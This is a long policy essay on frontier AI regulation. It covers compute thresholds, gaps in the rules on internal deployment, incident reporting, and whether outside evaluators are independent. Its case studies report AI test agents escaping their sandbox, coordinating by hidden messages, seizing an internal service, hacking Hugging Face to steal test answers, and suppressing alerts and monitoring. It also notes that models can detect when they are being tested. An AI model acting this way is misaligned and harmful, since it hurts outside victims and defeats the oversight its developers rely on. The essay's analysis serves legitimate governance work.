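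A company might divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with similar manoeuvres in other fields. Banking law, for example, has tests for whether companies are under common control, and labour law can treat related businesses as a single enterprise. There are also so few frontier developers that a sudden reorganisation would be easy to notice. California's revenue test already counts affiliates together. Companies that collaborate closely without common ownership would be a harder case, but Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer would help because it includes formal partnerships.

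Small companies with dangerous models are a more serious problem. If the cost of a capability fell by two thirds a year, a model that cost $900 million to develop today would cost $100 million after two years and about $11 million after four. Many companies could then build it without approaching the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on owning powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour large investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the most advanced developers would still need special oversight because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

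### Compute as a first filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, defends compute thresholds as the first of two stages. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the law would restrict only models whose results showed a real risk. Supporters do not claim that computation measures danger accurately, and regulators could raise the threshold if a generation of models proved harmless.

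Without a filter, every developer would have to run expensive tests, including start-ups whose models have almost no chance of being dangerous. A regulator can use compute to choose which models to examine before release, whereas the number of users and evidence of harm are known only afterwards. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer only has to run a round of tests.

Transformer also answers the worry that companies would hide large training runs, arguing that a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught. This is a reasonable argument against illegal evasion, but it doesn't apply to a developer that lawfully stays below the threshold. To cover capable models that need less training, Transformer suggests also counting reinforcement learning or inference toward the threshold,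 or including any model that performs as well as those above it.

The EU has a version of this last safeguard, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the act's wording suggests, because officials with limited resources need a clear cutoff and have probably relied on knowing the few leading companies. They would easily notice a new OpenAI model that fell below the threshold, but might not hear of an equally capable one from an unknown start-up until after its release.

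## Models used inside the company and incidents no one must report

Developers use some models only inside the company, to write code, analyse data and help build the next model. Officials are less likely to learn about these models than about released ones, which customers use, researchers test and rivals study. Many duties in the new AI laws begin only when a developer offers a model to somebody else.

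*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains how internal deployment differs from a public release. Companies train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and they log what customers do, but employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which attempt any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal model may also be able to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's code.

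### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the rules as of January 2026. They found that the rules left unclear when they applied to internal use, that assessments happened at fixed times while models kept changing, and that regulators lacked the information to know where to look.

| Gap | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When internal use counts | "Extensive" use, which the law does not define | Same wording, but only for models with a link to New York | Probably most working internal models, on an untested reading |
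| When the developer must reassess | At fixed intervals; the developer decides which model changes matter | Same | When capabilities change materially, in the developer's judgment |
| What the regulator learns | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries and a register of developers | Mainly a general description of safety processes, unless the model is on the market |

Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only for models it releases. The developer must also review its risk assessments when it decides to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Suppose 40 engineers try a new model in March, half the company uses it in April, and by June the model launches training runs overnight. The developer could say extensive use began in any of those months.

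The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. The act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties by themselves. Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most models in use inside companies. They also think the research exemption would not apply to a model that speeds up commercial development.

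Under the Code of Practice, a developer owes the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's capabilities and tests when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal model, the office would mainly receive the developer's general safety framework. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the developer would arguably owe the detailed report too.

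The second gap arises because internal models have no release dates. Customers dislike sudden changes, so public models come in versions that an assessor can examine one at a time. Inside the company, staff can retrain a model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into variants. Suppose a developer reassesses a model only when a single change improves its score on a hacking test by more than 5%. Twenty changes of 3% each would raise the score by 81% without triggering a reassessment. If the developer instead compared each version with the last one it had assessed, the second change would trigger a reassessment.

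A regulator must know that a model exists before it can ask for documents about it. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services every two years. The register lists the developers but not the models they use internally, which are harder to identify than the few frontier developers. The confidential summaries leave out the underlying test data, and neither state has a way to check them.

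Some of this has changed since January 2026. In August, the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents and evaluate models itself, but it must first know which internal models to ask about. Starting in 2028, Illinois will give auditors access to unredacted material, so they could examine evidence that California's summaries omit. Duties under New York's law start in January 2027, and nobody yet knows how the state's officials will interpret "extensive" use.

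### Reasons to keep a model internal

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to keep more of their most advanced models internal, some for as long as the models are in use. The main attraction is faster AI research. Skilled researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers at these companies, and a developer that can automate their work may improve its models faster, which speeds up its research further. Keeping a model internal also prevents rivals from studying it.

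Suppose releasing a model would bring a developer $800 million in sales. The computers that serve those customers could instead do research worth $500 million, and rivals that studied the model would take $400 million of the developer's future business. Release would therefore cost $900 million, and the developer would keep the model internal even without any AI laws. If rivals would take only $200 million, release would cost $700 million and the developer would go ahead. A rule that added $200 million to that cost would lead the developer to keep the model internal after all.

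An outsider would see the same result in both cases, so keeping a model internal is not evidence that a developer wanted to avoid oversight. Kwon and Casper argue that companies have strong incentives to avoid it, but they name no developer that has withheld a model to escape a rule. If the law imposed duties costing the same $200 million on internal use, the developer in the second case would pay that amount either way and would release the model.

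Developers also hold models back for safety. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help criminals as well as the people who fix those flaws. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed down its Astra model because of cyber risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Pressing developers to release such models sooner just to make them visible could do more harm than good.

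But keeping a model internal has its own risks. The model is a valuable target for thieves, and Kwon and Casper note that strong security is expensive and slows a company down when it is racing its rivals. Withholding a model also protects the public only from what other people might do with it, not from what the model does while the company is using or testing it.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

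In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. The prototype was responsible for most of the activity.

The test measured how well the models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a flaw in a service that supplied software to the test environment. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them.

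The warning signs had begun two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents leave messages for one another during training, and some reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking test. They decide not to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. |
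| 7 July | The tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led it to start investigating on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

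The direct damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents took about 17,600 actions in five days to reach those datasets.

### Why SB 53 reportedly did not apply

The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the intrusion did not trigger any disclosure duty under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, and there are no reports of injuries. There is also no sign of damage near $1 billion. The only category that requires no harm covers models that deceive their developers, and breaking through a network barrier is not necessarily deception.

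A clearer definition of extensive internal use might not have helped either, since the agents were taking a test rather than doing the company's ordinary work. The EU's Code of Practice is broader and requires its signatories, including OpenAI, to report serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release the model. As with the other break-ins, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act itself applies.

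Even a report to California would not have informed the public, because incident reports and summaries on internal use are exempt from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is closer to the kind of incident that SB 53 covers even when there is no physical harm, but outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI reported it to the state.

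### The states' response

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Relying on public reporting, they said the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked OpenAI to stop all such tests until it could show that it was able to run them safely. A long halt would deprive the company of one of the main ways in which a developer learns how dangerous a model is.

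The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the letter concerned a model OpenAI had "released". But OpenAI had not released the prototype, so duties that begin at release didn't apply to it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The inquiry also covered other cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). At about the same time, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

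On 16 November California sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, under laws much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped its test environment on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours.

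The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI company had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

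California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the case, their penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost far more. Older laws let California investigate and sue, but it opened its formal investigation only after the companies disclosed the intrusion.

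### The delayed notice to Australia

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports a broader allegation that agents entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

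A delay of this kind includes both the time a company takes to notice a breach and the time it then takes to tell the victim. Most of Australia's wait may have passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the Hugging Face intrusion, and it told CBS News that it had notified affected organisations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The public dates alone don't show how long OpenAI knew about the breach before telling Australia.

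SB 53's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a shorter deadline makes a company report sooner once it knows but gives it no reason to look harder for incidents. Searching old records can even hurt the company, since anything it finds may become a reportable incident. A separate duty to keep records and check them regularly would reduce this problem.

### What voluntary disclosure shows

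The earlier reporting condition, p > L/(F + L), suggests that a company still needs a legal duty to report incidents even if it has chosen to disclose one. Without that duty, the fine F is zero, so the detection probability p would have to be greater than 1 to meet the condition, which is impossible.

Companies do disclose incidents, so this version leaves something out. Customers may punish a cover-up more harshly than the incident itself. If the discovery of a cover-up would cost the developer an extra amount H, it reports when

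p > L/(L + H).

The extra loss H takes the place of the fine. If reporting an incident would cost the developer $400 million in business, and being caught covering it up would cost another $100 million, the developer reports only if the chance of discovery exceeds 80%.

By the time OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, the chance of discovery was probably close to 100%. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. OpenAI told the public quickly once it made the connection, but that is little evidence of what it would have done if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion.

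Anthropic's disclosures are somewhat better evidence of willingness to report. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. The company called the models' behaviour reckless, a judgment it could have left out. But its first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. By then, admitting such an incident was less damaging because Anthropic was not the first, and hiding one was riskier because journalists and officials were looking for similar cases, so self-interest would have led to the same decision as a commitment to openness.

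Nobody can count the incidents that companies have not disclosed. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had published about a third of the cases it described to investigators. Some of the others may have been minor, or the company may still have been reviewing them. Still, the comparison suggests that an authority with a subpoena can learn more than the public does from voluntary disclosure.

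### Reporting and inspection in aviation and nuclear power

Several other industries normally face oversight before a product goes on sale. Drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans before they test a new drug on people. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, among others. Common requirements included risk assessments, disclosure of important safety information and limits on who could use the material inside the organisation.

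Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommended a government reporting system similar to those in aviation and healthcare, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. An equivalent rule for AI would have covered the events of 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service.

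Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can also report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares its findings with the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation during the previous five years.

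AI companies have a similar reason to fear reporting. OpenAI gave investigators its own count of loss-of-control incidents, and the state put that number in a lawsuit. Other developers may decide to count less carefully. A protected reporting system could reduce the fine for a developer that promptly reports an unintentional incident, while leaving victims free to sue. But aviation's protection is for individuals, and a large company might rely on the reduced fines instead of working to prevent incidents. Denying the reduction for repeated incidents, much as aviation denies protection to people with recent violations, would limit this.

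Nuclear regulators rely less on what companies choose to tell them. US plant operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many lesser events. The commission also stations its own staff, called resident inspectors, at nuclear plants. Kwon and Casper note that these inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. The commission normally limits a posting to seven years so that inspectors don't become too close to the people they oversee.

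A resident inspector at OpenAI could have seen the security alert on 27 June and asked why the test was still running, but might not have understood the alert's importance. OpenAI's own incident leaders did not see at the time why the agents' messages mattered, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors saw problems but did not act quickly enough. A frontier developer may also run many experiments at once and change them every day, whereas a nuclear plant changes slowly.

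In September 2026, Newsom asked experts to consider requiring frontier developers to host an independent verification organisation in their laboratories, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* reported that Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that OpenAI pledged to match it. A company can withdraw voluntary access like this, whereas a nuclear operator has no right to remove its inspectors.

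### Extending the rules to training and testing

California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November. It recommends that independent organisations test models throughout training and development and give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That figure could be an early sign that a company was relying heavily on an internal model. The recommendations need new legislation to become binding, and legislators do not return until 7 December 2026. OpenAI has itself asked California to extend SB 53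 to models in training and evaluation.

The shorter deadline would have made little difference to the announcement about Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the public within two days of its 19 July alert, but it could have mattered earlier. If the law had covered the events of 5 July, the state would have received a report by 7 July under a 48-hour deadline, four days before agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Under a 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 20 July.

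Kwon and Casper suggest applying duties to a model based on what it does, whatever the company calls the activity. A model might qualify if the company relied on it for important work, gave it access to sensitive systems or ran it with reduced safeguards. This would have covered the Hugging Face test. But usually only the developer would know whether its model met these criteria. Alternatively, the duties could apply once the total computation a company used to run a model passed a set threshold. Officials could check that more easily, but, like a training threshold, it would be only a rough proxy for danger.

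Fuller reports would reveal more of a company's secrets, such as test results and research methods, and a leak could harm the company by helping its rivals. A leak could also help criminals if a report described a software flaw that nobody had fixed yet. A developer could send the authority a short notice at once and hold back the technical details until the flaw is repaired. The authority would still need secure systems and staff able to use what it received. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle confidential information of this kind.

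Precautions during testing also slow research. OpenAI said its stricter controls after the intrusion came "at the cost of research velocity", and The Next Web reported that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Such delays would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to follow the same rule.

The number of staff the authority would need depends mainly on what counts as an incident. If five developers each reported 80 cases a year and each case took 20 hours to review, it would need about five full-time reviewers. A duty to report every unexpected action would be unmanageable. OpenAI's review after the intrusion covered millions of model runs, and if only one in a thousand contained something unexpected, such a duty would have produced thousands of reports. A narrower duty could cover only cases where a model got past a security control,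 which would include the events of 5 July.

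## Tests and audits that the tested firm controls

Even an authority that can see every report depends on the evidence behind those reports, and developers produce most of that evidence. A developer can influence what the authority learns by deciding what to test, who does the testing and how much of the results to share.

Each decision can lower the detection probability. Let t be the chance that a test exposes a danger that exists, r the chance that the tester then reports it honestly, and s the chance that the finding reaches the authority intact. The danger comes to light with probability

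p = t × r × s.

If all three are 70%, p is 34%, just enough to deter the developer from the earlier examples, which would pay $200 million to comply and faces a $600 million fine. If the tester reports honestly only 40% of the time, p falls to 20%, and even a perfect test would raise it only to 28%. Better tests therefore achieve little when the tester has a reason not to report problems.

### Volkswagen's diesel tests

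New cars in the United States must meet emission limits before they go on sale. Manufacturers ran most of the tests themselves, in a laboratory with the car on rollers, and the EPA checked a sample. The test followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as how little the steering wheel moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. This was evasion, because US law bans such software.

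Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to study three diesel cars. In 2013 the university's researchers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads, mainly in California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that diesel technology was not the problem.

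Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, more than a year after the researchers published their results, and only when regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

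An AI model can also behave differently during a test without being programmed to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, as one reason a test just before release is not enough. The remedy that worked for cars can also be used for released models, since anyone can pay to use them, but not for models used only inside the firm.

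### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. It authorises some of their employees to check designs on its behalf, while the manufacturers still pay them. The FAA would otherwise need many more engineers, and the manufacturers' staff know the aircraft best.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new 737 MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. The MAX had new flight control software, MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without pilot action. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further.

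In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The two had learned that MCAS had been extended to low speeds and did not tell the group. The group then left MCAS out of its report, and pilot manuals and training also omitted it. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

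The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found a similar failure among the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the authorised employees knew about this and did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

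Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and a manufacturer that interferes with their work faces penalties. These changes protect the testers, but they help less if the company hides a design change from the testers as well as from the agency, because even honest testers can report only what they know.

### The Gujarat experiment

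Scandals show that a conflict of interest can cause harm, but not how often it does or whether a different arrangement would help. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on both questions. It reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions. The rules were severe on paper. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and if a plant failed to submit an audit, the regulator could close it or cut off its water and electricity. No auditor could work for the same plant for more than three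 years in a row.

In practice nobody trusted the audits. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for one on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

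- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

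Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. The checks showed that 29% of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

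A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution varies among plants). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. If the regulator had ignored bad readings, better audits would have given plants little reason to clean up.

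Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but they argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. With rechecks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would choose whom to hire. An assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip the measurements. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest part could not expect the same result.

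Two features of the experiment limit what it shows even for Gujarat. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day of the visit, much as polluters near American air monitors did. About 30% of the plants under either system submitted no audit in a given year. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the findings may not hold in other industries or countries.

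### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Frontier developers mostly choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did. Illinois's annual audits will not change this, because the developer will hire the auditor. The auditor will have to explain how it handled conflicts of interest, which will inform readers of a conflict but not remove it.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It argues instead for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with an employee's access. Apollo tests models for developers, so organisations like it would get more work under this proposal. Its argument is still sound, because the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never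 going to be released.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators such access, and the most developed arrangement so far is Anthropic's with METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about risk. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the access of the company's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Other evaluators get less, because Anthropic has set up three levels of access:

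| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | One narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is at the first level and is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons. The company can keep findings at the first level private. At the other levels, evaluators can publicly dispute a redaction, but without revealing the redacted text.

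OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research and METR. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He hopes the agreements are a first step and not a retreat. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on.

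How evaluators are paid also varies. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees from developers, although they give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer while doing other significant business with it.

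Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the staff who run the two companies' joint business would still want to keep it. That is enough to create the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI firm still needs the firm's permission to get access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on the company because it has too few staff and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the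 audit.

Company staff can also affect what evaluators learn. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC story that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

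### Reasons not to look for a danger

The most effective way for a developer to keep a finding from an overseer is to avoid discovering it. Whether this benefits the developer depends on how much harm a discovery would do to it.

Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous capability. A finding would legally require the developer to spend $200 million on safeguards. Without the test, the developer pays for no safeguards, but the capability, if present, would cost it an average of $150 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Testing therefore costs an average of $5 million + 0.2 × $200 million = $45 million, while not testing costs 0.2 × $150 million = $30 million. Because not testing costs less, the developer skips the test, even if the capability would cost the public billions.

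In general, if m is the price of the test, q the chance that the danger exists, G the cost of the safeguards and D the developer's own loss from an undiscovered danger, it tests only when

D > G + m/q.

In the example, D would have to exceed $225 million. If the chance of danger were only 2%, that threshold would rise to $450 million. The incentive to test is therefore weakest for unlikely dangers, which may include the worst ones.

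A law can reverse this by requiring the safeguards unless a test has ruled the danger out. Not testing then costs $200 million and testing still costs $45 million, so the developer tests. But it would prefer a bad test. One that misses half of all dangers would lead to safeguards only 10% of the time, at an average cost of $20 million. The dangers it missed would cost the developer another $15 million on average. With the price of the test, the total is $40 million, compared with $45 million for a good test. Such a law therefore needs someone other than the developer to judge whether the test was good enough.

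California's SB 53 creates a mild version of the problem, because a developer that makes fewer assessments of internal use has less to report to the state. This incentive is limited because the developer must also follow its own published framework, which must cover internal use.

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has skipped a test to avoid a legal duty. Developers spend heavily on tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI was running one when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers may fund these tests because they care about safety, because they fear accidents, or because few expensive legal duties yet depend on the results. The last reason will weaken if lawmakers attach stricter duties to the results.

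### METR's assessments of Anthropic

The fullest outside scrutiny of a frontier developer so far is a pair of documents that METR published on 5 November 2026 about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model, and it is nearly impossible to measure from outside the company.

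METR had an unusual amount of access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computation and research efficiency, internal surveys and time with its researchers. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a few requests for information. METR audited records rather than testing the unreleased models, because it neither requested nor received access to them.

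Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. One important measure, a combined benchmark score, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

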